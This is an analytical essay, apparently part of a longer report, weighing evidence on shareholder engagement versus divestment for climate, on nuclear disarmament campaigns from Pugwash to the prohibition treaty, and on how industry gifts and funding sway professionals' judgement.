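The cleanest evidence comes from a field experiment in *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024). Heeb and Kölbel worked with a provider of stock indices, the lists of companies that many funds copy. From 1,227 companies that had no science-based target, they chose 300 at random to receive a letter.

The provider's chief executive addressed each letter to the chair of the company's board. The letter encouraged the company to commit to a target so that it could stay in the provider's climate indices. The indices' rules would cut the weight of companies without a target each year, to zero in 2030 (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025, *Climate Engagement*).

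After one year, 21.0% of the companies that got the letter had made a commitment, compared with 15.7% of the others. That is about 16 extra companies out of 300 from a single letter. In the updated version of the paper, *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Heeb and Kölbel put the effect at 6.4 percentage points within two years. They also say the letter reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years.

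The researchers chose the companies at random, so the result cannot be due to investors picking easy cases. This makes the 18% figure some of the best evidence that engagement can lower emissions. But it is surprisingly large. If it is a simple average across all the companies that got the letter, the extra 6.4% that set or promised targets could not account for it even if they had cut their emissions to zero. The letter may also have led to cuts at companies that would have set a target anyway, or the true effect may be smaller than 18%. Another experiment like this would be valuable.

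Heeb and Kölbel attribute the effect to a feasible request combined with a credible threat of exit. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the threat, because the index rules were public and applied equally to companies that got no letter. The letter added a personal request and the certainty that someone senior had heard about the rule. To measure the threat's contribution, researchers would need to send some companies the same request without mentioning the index.

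### When pension funds change hands

None of these studies directly compares owning shares with selling them. *Divestment and Engagement* (Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu, 2024) comes closer by tracking the shareholdings of 29 American public pension funds from 2010 to 2021. It classes a fund as green if Democrats controlled it, based on the party of its trustees or the state's governor.

This gets around the selection problem because an election can make a fund greener without anything changing at the companies it owns. The researchers also used the fact that pension funds try to keep a fixed share of their money in the stock market. If a fund's property investments rise in value, it has to buy more shares to restore the balance, for reasons unrelated to any company's emissions.

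They matched the shareholdings with government data on 5,241 industrial facilities owned by 685 companies. When green funds' stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions from its plants fell by about 3% over four years. When other public pension funds' stakes rose, emissions stayed the same or went up, although the increase was not always statistically significant.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that divestment may increase emissions, because green investors who sell their shares may be selling to buyers who care less about emissions. CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, made a similar argument against a state divestment bill. But Kahn and colleagues tracked ordinary changes in ownership, not a public campaign to sell.

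The evidence that talking caused the cuts is also indirect, because the researchers observed shareholdings, not conversations. The link between shareholdings and cuts was stronger for funds known for actively engaging managers. Green funds were no more hostile in their votes than other funds, and their ownership did not lead to noticeably more shareholder proposals. Persuasion is the most likely remaining explanation.

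Companies made the cuts mainly by generating less electricity at their dirtiest plants. They did not file more patents for green technology, and there was little sign that they had sold dirty plants. But if competitors' plants generated that electricity instead, total emissions fell by less than these figures. The data also leave out emissions abroad and those of suppliers and customers.

### Why a vote can do what a sale cannot

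The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a theoretical reason to prefer voice in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can pay to stop polluting. Investors dislike risk and spread their money across many companies, and some care at least a little about the harm pollution does to others. Those investors can sell their shares, which affects companies only through the share price, or keep them and take part in a binding majority vote.

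A hypothetical company worth $1 billion does $100 million of harm to outsiders through its pollution, and it could switch to a clean process for $40 million. A shareholder who owns 0.01% of the company would lose $4,000 if it switched. Everyone else would gain about $60 million, which is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders. If this shareholder values a dollar to someone else at only a tenth of a cent, the gain to others counts for about $60,000, which easily justifies voting for the switch. The vote can therefore pass even if most shareholders care only slightly about other people.

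Selling shares is a much weaker way to cut emissions than talking to companies. It lowers the share price because the buyers, who do not mind the pollution, want a discount for holding more of one risky company than they would like. Suppose the company loses $5 million in value for every tenth of its investors who sell. A manager who cares only about the share price will switch to cleaner production if the total loss is greater than the cost of switching.

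The table compares the two strategies for this company and for another of the same value that could switch for only $8 million.

| Investors who care | Loss in value if they all sell | Switching costs $40 million | Switching costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | Neither strategy works | Selling works, but they would lose a vote |
| 60% | $30 million | Only voting works | Both strategies work |

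So selling can work when concerned investors are a minority and the change is cheap. Kahn and colleagues say the model implies that neither strategy achieves the best outcome for society under realistic conditions, but that engagement may do better if most investors care about others.

Shareholder votes on climate proposals are often only advisory, and making them easier to hold may not reduce emissions. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) studied an unexpected change in US guidelines that let shareholders bring more climate proposals to a vote. Share prices of high-emitting companies fell by 1.6%, but the study found no evidence that the companies reduced their emissions or promised to.

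The evidence therefore supports engagement more than it supports the model's explanation of why engagement works. The green pension funds seem to have influenced companies mostly by persuasion, and the index provider did not use a shareholder vote at all.

The example also leaves out a drawback of selling everything, which is that an oil company gains nothing from a fund by polluting a little less if that fund will never buy its shares. Kahn and colleagues cite theoretical work by Alex Edmans and others finding that investors may achieve more by holding shares in dirty companies that have improved. The index provider's rule had a similar advantage, because any company could keep its place by setting a target.

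An investor can also sell its shares as a last resort. The Church of England, a founding member of Climate Action 100+, sold its oil and gas shares after Shell and BP weakened their emission targets in 2023. The sale may have made other investors' threats to sell more believable, but the Church could no longer make that threat itself.

### Does divestment work through stigma and politics?

Campaigners for divestment from fossil fuels or nuclear weapons makers often reply that they want to mark the industry as disreputable, not lower its share price. When a church or university publicly sells its shares for this reason, it may become easier for politicians to act. On this view, it hardly matters that an earlier study cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the South Africa divestment campaign had no effect on the share prices of companies doing business there.

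The reply points out a gap in the evidence. Suppose divestment helped to pass a national carbon tax that made every company cut its emissions by 10%. A study that compared companies within that country would find no effect, because the companies whose shares investors had sold would have changed no more than the others. The main studies of engagement would also miss an effect that was the same for all companies.

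But divestment may have no political effect. None of these studies measured whether it changed a law or shifted public opinion. Researchers could test this by comparing similar places where large institutions divested at different times, and checking whether voters or legislators then became more willing to restrict fossil fuels.

A related worry is that green investment makes people feel the problem is being solved and so weakens their support for laws. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, tested this with 2,051 Swiss residents around a real referendum on a climate law. Giving people the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not reduce their support for regulation, even though they seemed to overestimate what the fund would achieve. This is some evidence against one political objection to working through financial markets, but it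 doesn't show whether divestment wins support for laws.

Political attention can also hurt investors, including those who talk to companies instead of selling their shares. In 2021 Texas banned public investment in funds that boycott energy companies, and in 2022 it named BlackRock among its targets. Yet Derrien and colleagues found no sign that BlackRock was selling its shares in the companies it engaged on climate. Republicans in Congress accused Climate Action 100+, which does not call for divestment, of acting as a "climate cartel".

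### Movements without shares or votes

Most campaign groups own no shares, so they can't sell them or vote against directors. This probably makes their arguments less persuasive. A manager may listen to a pension fund because it could vote against the board next year, even if it never does. A campaign group making the same arguments should expect to have less effect than Kahn and colleagues' results suggest.

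The index provider is a closer parallel, because its influence came from controlling a list that companies wanted to be on. A movement may also control something a company wants, such as an endorsement or a place at a conference, and can offer it if the company takes a specific step by a certain date. But being in a stock index attracts investment and most conference invitations do not, so campaigners can easily overestimate how much an executive would mind losing an invitation.

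Withholding recognition has one advantage over selling shares, because a company can usually find another buyer for its shares but cannot as easily replace the approval of a respected, independent critic.

Also, hundreds of companies had already made the commitment requested in the letter, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a movement asked a company to abandon its main product.

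BlackRock's voting record suggests a further risk for protest groups that hold talks with companies. BlackRock could support managers during talks and still vote against them later, but a protest group may have only public criticism to use as pressure. If it stops criticizing the company to keep the talks friendly, the company has little reason to concede anything.

Companies seem much more willing to promise change than to make it, especially when the deadline is decades away. Campaigners who get a meeting should ask for something that the current executives will have to deliver and outsiders can check.

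## Whom did the nuclear disarmament movement talk to, and whom did it shun?

Governments order nuclear weapons and decide whether to use them, laboratories design them, and contractors build the parts. Campaigners could therefore engage or refuse to engage leaders with quite different powers. A contractor's chief executive could stop production of a component, but the government could then order it from another company. Only a government could scrap the weapons, and it would usually want its rivals to do the same.

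The movement never settled on one approach. Some scientists talked privately to colleagues from the other side of the Cold War. Other campaigners marched or boycotted a manufacturer, and more recently some helped write a treaty without the nuclear-armed states.

### The Pugwash conferences

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling for nuclear weapons to be abolished and for talks between East and West. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting and hosted it on his estate, as the historian John Krige recounts in a set of reviews, *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). Eaton was easier to defend as a funder than the weapons makers who later paid for some nuclear policy research.

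The organisers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and mostly avoided publicity, so scientists could take an opponent's argument seriously without committing their governments to anything.

In practice, many participants had close ties to their governments. Soviet authorities decided which scientists from the Eastern bloc could attend. Until China tested its first bomb in 1964 and withdrew, the Chinese Communist Party briefed its delegates on what to say and debriefed them when they got home. The Americans included Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. Krige remarks that nobody needed to groom Wiesner because he would present official Washington's views anyway.

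These ties made Pugwash less independent but more useful. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, so it kept track of what its delegates heard there. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study for funders of work on the risk of war, one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leadership.

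### Changing Soviet minds about missile defence

The best-documented claim for Pugwash concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s, many American scientists thought these weapons would make nuclear war more likely, even though they sound purely defensive.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and each builds a defence that can stop 300. If one strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's missiles, the victim can fire back only 200, and the attacker's defence stops them all. Without the defence, those 200 would get through, and fear of them might prevent the attack. The defences therefore give both countries a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to build more missiles in calmer times so that enough would survive a first strike.

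American scientists put this case to their Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites, later reduced to one.

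The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that the scientists had a real influence on this outcome. Rani checked the argument one step at a time, and the evidence gets weaker as it gets closer to the decision:

- The conferences did not produce the idea. American scientists had worked it out already and came to persuade.
- They did persuade people. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after credited those meetings.
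- The Soviet scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to others who would make the decision. But there is very little direct evidence of what they told them.
- It is unclear whether their advice was necessary. Soviet leaders may already have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing.

Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and that they still had hopes for it. The scientists' advice would have been crucial only in the second case, and even then the leaders could have heard the same argument elsewhere. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes how US defence secretary Robert McNamara explained it in person to a bemused Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit lunch in June 1967. So the chance that Pugwash made the difference is probably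 somewhat less than even, which would still be impressive for a series of scientific meetings.

Rani chose this case because it looked like one of the biggest successes of unofficial diplomacy. It shows what private talks can achieve at their best, but it is weak evidence of what they usually achieve.

The talks had some unusual advantages. When they began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear strategy, so without the talks the Soviets probably would not have heard the argument from someone they trusted. The Americans also had years to make their case. And Soviet leaders had other reasons to want what the Americans were asking for, since an arms control agreement would improve relations with the United States.

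### The test ban and Gorbachev's restraint

Evangelista makes similar claims about nuclear testing and about Soviet policy in the 1980s. In his lecture slides, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he quotes an internal Soviet report from 1972 that credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties, including the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But Millionshchikov, who wrote the report, led the Soviet Pugwash group by then and, as Evangelista acknowledges elsewhere, wanted the government to keep supporting it. He therefore had a reason to overstate what Pugwash had achieved.

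The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Public fear of fallout is a strong rival explanation for it. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Krige points out that even the US State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to growing public attention to fallout. The treaty's terms also fit that explanation, because they stopped the tests that spread the most fallout and let both sides keep testing underground.

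In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. He later proposed eliminating nuclear weapons. *The End of the Cold War* (Abrams, 2001), a favourable review of Evangelista's book, says that neither the decision nor the proposal came from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. Abrams credits both partly to scientists, doctors and other outsiders who had talked to the Soviets for years.

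One of those conversations took place in Moscow in April 1985. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists was trying to change the Soviet position that there could be no disarmament while the United States pursued "Star Wars", President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Stone told the Soviets to pursue disarmament first, arguing that Americans would lose interest in the shield once both sides were cutting their missiles.

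Evangelista also lists other reasons for Soviet restraint, including the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War. These could have persuaded Gorbachev without any advice from abroad. Evangelista adds that scientists had privileged access to Soviet leaders but had to compete with other groups for attention in Washington. This may explain why his best examples are changes in Soviet policy. The United States did not join Gorbachev's moratorium.

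### Did arms control tame disarmament?

Some of Pugwash's members thought the conferences had abandoned their purpose. The manifesto that inspired the conferences had called for abolition, but by the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates were discussing how to make deterrence more stable, which meant that both countries would keep enough weapons to destroy each other. Japanese members objected, and some of them thought "the policy of depending on nuclear weapons for the prevention of war" betrayed the manifesto.

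The missile defence treaty, the conferences' best claim to success, strengthens the Japanese scientists' complaint because it depended on spreading the theory they rejected. The Americans worked hard to convince their Soviet colleagues that each side should stay vulnerable to the other's missiles.

Whether this counts as co-optation depends on what the scientists believed beforehand. Many of the Americans had never been outsiders. Around 1960, Wiesner and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty took part in an arms control seminar with Henry Kissinger and the strategist Thomas Schelling. In 1967 Doty called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but thought it had worked. People like these had probably never expected abolition soon, so contact with officials did not turn them away from it. Others saw deterrence as a necessary step towards disarmament.

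Krige describes how the Pugwash conferences went from having "a strong left-wing dissident complexion" to being more orthodox as they attracted senior policymakers. Some of this change came from the organisers inviting different people. But it probably also put pressure on those who still wanted abolition to argue in terms the newcomers would take seriously.

The charge describes the agenda fairly, but it is weaker as a criticism because a more radical Pugwash probably could not have achieved abolition. Soviet leaders probably would not have kept sending delegates to a meeting that demanded they disarm. But the movement could have kept private talks about limits from becoming the main thing people meant by disarmament.

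### The Freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, American campaigners appealed to voters. The arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and voters in several states approved it. In June 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year.

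Reagan never accepted a freeze, but he became more conciliatory towards the Soviet Union from early 1984. In 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. The treaty went further than a freeze, which would have halted production without destroying existing weapons.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of Reagan's shift in policy by 20 to 40 percentage points, and of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. He spent only a few hours on each case study and says he has taken part in protests himself, so these are informed guesses. Still, his ranges convey the uncertainty better than a claim that the Freeze either won or failed.

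The lower figure for the treaties makes sense because they also needed Gorbachev, who took power more than a year after Reagan changed his tone. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons for his own reasons. The campaign's main effect may have been to make it politically risky for a president to offer nothing on arms control. Its critics can reply that voters re-elected Reagan by a landslide in 1984, so the risk can't have been very high.

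A protest movement in Soviet Kazakhstan had a more visible effect. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov led the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement, which began protesting in 1989 against tests at Semipalatinsk, the largest Soviet test site. Harrison reports that it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The site closed two years later, and Kazakhstan's president acknowledged that the protests had been key. The Soviet state was already weakening, which probably helped, but it is much easier to link protests to a cancelled test than to a treaty signed years later.

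### The boycott of General Electric

In 1984 INFACT, an American campaign group that had already run a six-year boycott of Nestlé, started a campaign against companies that made nuclear weapons. It chose the contractor General Electric (GE) because the company had worked on these weapons for 50 years and, in INFACT's view, led the industry in promoting them. GE also sold light bulbs and refrigerators, which ordinary people could refuse to buy.

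The boycott began on 12 June 1986 with support from trade unions, religious groups, health associations and some GE shareholders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. INFACT wanted GE to stop making nuclear weapons and to cut back its promotion of them.

Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989) reports that more than 270,000 people had signed pledges by the start of 1989, and that INFACT estimated over 3 million were taking part in the boycott. INFACT also asked hospitals to buy their scanners from GE's competitors, and claimed substantial progress, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992). In March 1992, INFACT's film about GE, *Deadly Deception*, won an Academy Award.

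That November, GE announced it would sell its aerospace division, which made its nuclear weapons components, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT ended the boycott when GE completed its exit in April 1993. "We won," its director, Kathryn Mulvey, later told Multinational Monitor.

The business press had other explanations for GE's sale of its aerospace unit. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, reported that people who followed GE thought the sale was typical of a company that readily dropped businesses that did not meet its criteria. The Cold War had also just ended, and an analyst quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* expected US defence spending to fall by 5% in real terms within five years. The analyst said many companies were either leaving the business or buying a bigger share of what remained.

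If companies that faced no boycott were also leaving nuclear weapons production, GE might have left without INFACT's boycott. GE called its exit a "business decision". In *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, an interview published by the divestment campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb, a leader of INFACT's successor organisation replied that the boycott was meant to lead to a business decision, because boycotts work by changing a company's costs and benefits.

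The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the costs were large. Suppose 4 million people, INFACT's estimate for 1990, each spent $50 a year less on GE products, and GE would have made a tenth of that in profit. The boycott would then have cost GE $20 million a year, which is small next to a $3.05 billion sale. Lost contracts for expensive hospital scanners could have added much more, and so could damage to the brand. In the same interview, the campaigners claim that GE spent four times as much on brand advertising in 1989 as in the previous four years combined. Records of GE's internal deliberations would settle the question, but unlike the cigarette companies, GE never had to publish millions of pages of its documents.

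INFACT's successor has since become more cautious about the boycott's effect. *The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (Hartung, 2024), written with the organisation, says only that the boycott "helped secure" GE's exit. That is plausible, because the boycott may have made GE quicker to sell a division it was already inclined to drop.

The work continued after GE's exit. Martin Marietta bought the division and merged two years later with Lockheed to form Lockheed Martin, now one of the largest American weapons contractors. In *General Electric on parole*, Burch (1993) celebrated the sale but noted that GE received two seats on Martin Marietta's board as part of the deal and that two of the campaign's key demands were still unmet. The new owner sold nothing to households, so the next boycott would have been much harder to organise. Green pension funds face a similar problem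 when they sell their shares, because the buyer may care less than the seller did.

### Don't Bank on the Bomb

The campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb applies similar pressure through finance. It publicly names companies that help make nuclear weapons and the banks and funds that invest in them, and asks those investors to stop.

There seems to be no good evidence that divestment has made a company give up nuclear weapons work. It is less promising economically than fossil fuel divestment, because the customer is a government that can pay more if it has to. If divestment raised the interest rate on $1 billion of a contractor's debt by half a percentage point, the contractor would pay an extra $5 million a year. It could try to add that to the price of its next contract, and a government that considers the weapons essential would probably agree.

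The campaign's better argument, as with fossil fuels, is that divestment stigmatises the industry, though nobody has measured whether it does. The argument also depends on a widely accepted rule that nuclear weapons are illegitimate, which the prohibition treaty was meant to provide.

### A treaty without the nuclear-armed states

After decades, many campaigners stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments without nuclear weapons worked with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) to negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in July 2017. It bans members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since.

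This exclusion differs from the one in Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty. Nuclear-armed states may join the nuclear ban treaty, which provides for an international authority to verify that they have eliminated their weapons programmes, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They may also attend its conferences as observers. The other governments denied them a veto over the text by going ahead without them, but did not refuse to talk to them.

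The treaty took effect in 2021. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that by December 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. Together they make up just over half of the UN's membership. The treaty also obliges members to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and to clean up contaminated land, which they can do without the nuclear powers' cooperation.

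The treaty has not removed any warheads, and most allies of the nuclear powers have also not joined it. Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks in war, declined to attend the treaty's first review conference even as an observer. Its foreign minister said that achieving a world without nuclear weapons required involving the countries that had them, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*.

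There is little sign yet that the treaty has changed how the nuclear powers think. In November 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, told the American and Russian presidents at a summit in Shenzhen that nuclear weapons must be "completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". ICAN drew attention to the remark, but Asagiri points out that Xi used similar words in early 2017, before the treaty existed, and that China has long claimed to support abolition.

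### Two conferences in 2026

Japan's objection is less persuasive because talks that include the nuclear powers have been going badly. In May 2026, a four-week review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites a dispute over Iran as one important reason. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

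Delegates had already weakened the draft by then. The fourth revision dropped several of the stronger statements on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The countries that wanted disarmament got neither the strong text nor an agreement. Similarly, environmental groups' concessions to companies did not save the US climate bill.

The prohibition treaty's review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December, went far more smoothly. Its members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up a voluntary scheme to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. More countries took part than at any earlier meeting of the treaty's members, according to Parke's *Exciting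 conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), written for ICAN. The March 2025 meeting had drawn 55 members and 31 observers, according to the Arms Control Association.

The joint declaration from the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference, in New York, attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". It also promised "dialogue with states both party and not party to the treaty", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). No state that relied on nuclear weapons for its own defence had a vote at the conference. The Japanese members of Pugwash had made the same criticism of deterrence to American and Soviet colleagues in the 1960s and lost the argument.

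That explains why the members agreed so easily and why the agreement does so little to bind countries with nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia own about 86% of the world's nuclear warheads. A failed conference that includes them may still do some good if it keeps the Non-Proliferation Treaty alive, since far fewer countries have the bomb than analysts in the 1960s feared. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that steady pressure from countries without nuclear weapons will not transform the nuclear powers' behaviour on its own, but could make obstruction more politically damaging. The prohibition treaty gives those countries a place to organise such pressure. It would be unreasonable to expect more from the treaty within five years, but the pressure should not count as a result until a nuclear power has responded to it.

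### What each approach changed

| Approach | Whom campaigners tried to move | Clearest change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Scientists who advised governments | A leading Soviet scientist became more sympathetic to limits on missile defence | Soviet leaders might have accepted the limits anyway |
| The Freeze | American voters and Congress | The House passed a freeze resolution | Reagan and Gorbachev had their own reasons to reach a deal |
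| Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement | Soviet authorities | They cancelled 11 of 18 tests | The Soviet state was already weakening |
| GE boycott | A contractor and its customers | GE left the business | GE may have left anyway, and another company took over the work |
| Don't Bank on the Bomb | Banks and pension funds | None measured | Governments can cover contractors' higher costs |
| Prohibition treaty | Governments without the weapons | 75 countries accepted a ban | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

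The evidence is strongest for changes in what someone thought or did soon after the contact or protest, and much weaker for changes in the number of weapons, which depended on many other people and events.

Private contact has a better record here than it had with tobacco companies. One reason is that Soviet leaders did not want a nuclear war either, so the American scientists could honestly argue that a limit on missile defences would make both countries safer. A cigarette company had no such interest in helping people quit. The Americans also asked for a limit that a leader could accept while staying in power and keeping nuclear weapons. The Japanese scientists were right that this fell far short of disarmament.

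Governments can also undo such limits more easily than activists tend to expect. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving their arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. The scientists who helped bring about the 1972 agreement relied on leaders who wanted one, and neither private contact nor public protest has so far persuaded those leaders' successors to replace it.

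## How do contact, hospitality and money change the people who accept them?

It is hard to tell whether contact with policymakers made Pugwash's older members more orthodox or whether the organisers invited different people. Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology have studied the same problem with much better data.

Contact with an industry could change someone's judgement in at least four ways. People who accept a gift may want to return the favour. People who depend on a company for money may avoid upsetting it. Critics who take no money may still hold back so that executives keep talking to them. And most people find it uncomfortable to disagree with everyone else in the room.

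The evidence that contact, hospitality and money change people is uneven. Experiments show that groups can cause people to conform, but most tested strangers in a laboratory. Studies of gifts and funding look at real decisions by professionals, but most show only a correlation between the money and the judgement.

### A meal worth less than $20

Drug companies often promote their drugs to American doctors over a meal. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked federal records of these meals to the prescriptions that 279,669 doctors wrote for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The meals cost less than $20 on average. For each of four brand-name drugs, doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting the drug were more likely to choose it over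 its alternatives.

| Drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Implied share after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes a doctor would prescribe at the average rate without the meal. On that assumption, even the largest ratio amounts to about seven extra prescriptions in a thousand.

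DeJong and colleagues rightly describe the link between meals and prescribing as an association, not cause and effect. Their meal records start in August 2013 but their prescription data cover the whole year, so some doctors may have favoured the drug before they accepted a meal. Sales representatives also have good reason to buy meals for doctors who already prescribe it often. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drug more, but that would happen whether the meals changed their prescribing or representatives spent more on doctors who already favoured the drug.

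Even if the meals changed prescribing, gratitude might not be the reason, because the doctors probably also heard a sales pitch. To isolate the effect of the meal, a company would have to give all the doctors the same pitch and choose half of them at random to get lunch.

### Paying for research

The best-known study of industry money and scientific judgement, *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998), examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

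News coverage made the result sound even stronger. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but 88 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. About 94% of reviews by affiliated authors found no harm, compared with 13% of other reviews, so affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, partly because only two affiliated reviews disagreed with the industry.

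A sevenfold difference is still enormous, but some of it is probably a selection effect, because a company that wanted a reassuring review could look for a scientist who already doubted the danger. Selection hardly matters to readers of the reviews, since the industry has skewed the literature either way. But a scientist deciding whether to accept a grant can't tell from these figures how often the money changed anyone's mind.

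The pattern is weaker in medicine generally. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 40 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 51 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

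The sponsored studies did not look worse on standard checks of method, and they were more often properly blinded, meaning participants or researchers did not know who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Bias may also enter before a trial starts, for example if the company compares its drug with a weak rival. Or companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference is not bias. Cochrane's reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" better results, which is a stronger causal claim than comparisons of this kind can support.

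Other fields vary:

- Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the whole study.
- Among the most cited clinical trials of 2019 to 2022 with some industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that industry alone had funded and 80% of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.
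- In surgery, only five of 11 studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Most of the 11 had chosen their samples fairly arbitrarily.

### What charities write after a grant

Campaign groups can learn more from a study of American charities. US agencies must invite public comments before they finalise a regulation. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. In the year after a donation, a charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor.

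The timing makes this better evidence than a comparison of groups that take money with groups that do not. An oil company and a wildlife charity might both comment on most drilling rules even without a grant, so Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself in other years. If a pair normally had a 5% chance of commenting on the same rule, the estimate implies a chance of nearly 9% after a donation.

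Recent grantees' comments were also closer in content to their corporate donor's than other charities' comments on the same rule were. This was not because grantee and donor were using similar words to disagree. The agency's explanation of its final rule more closely resembled the company's comment when a recent grantee had also commented.

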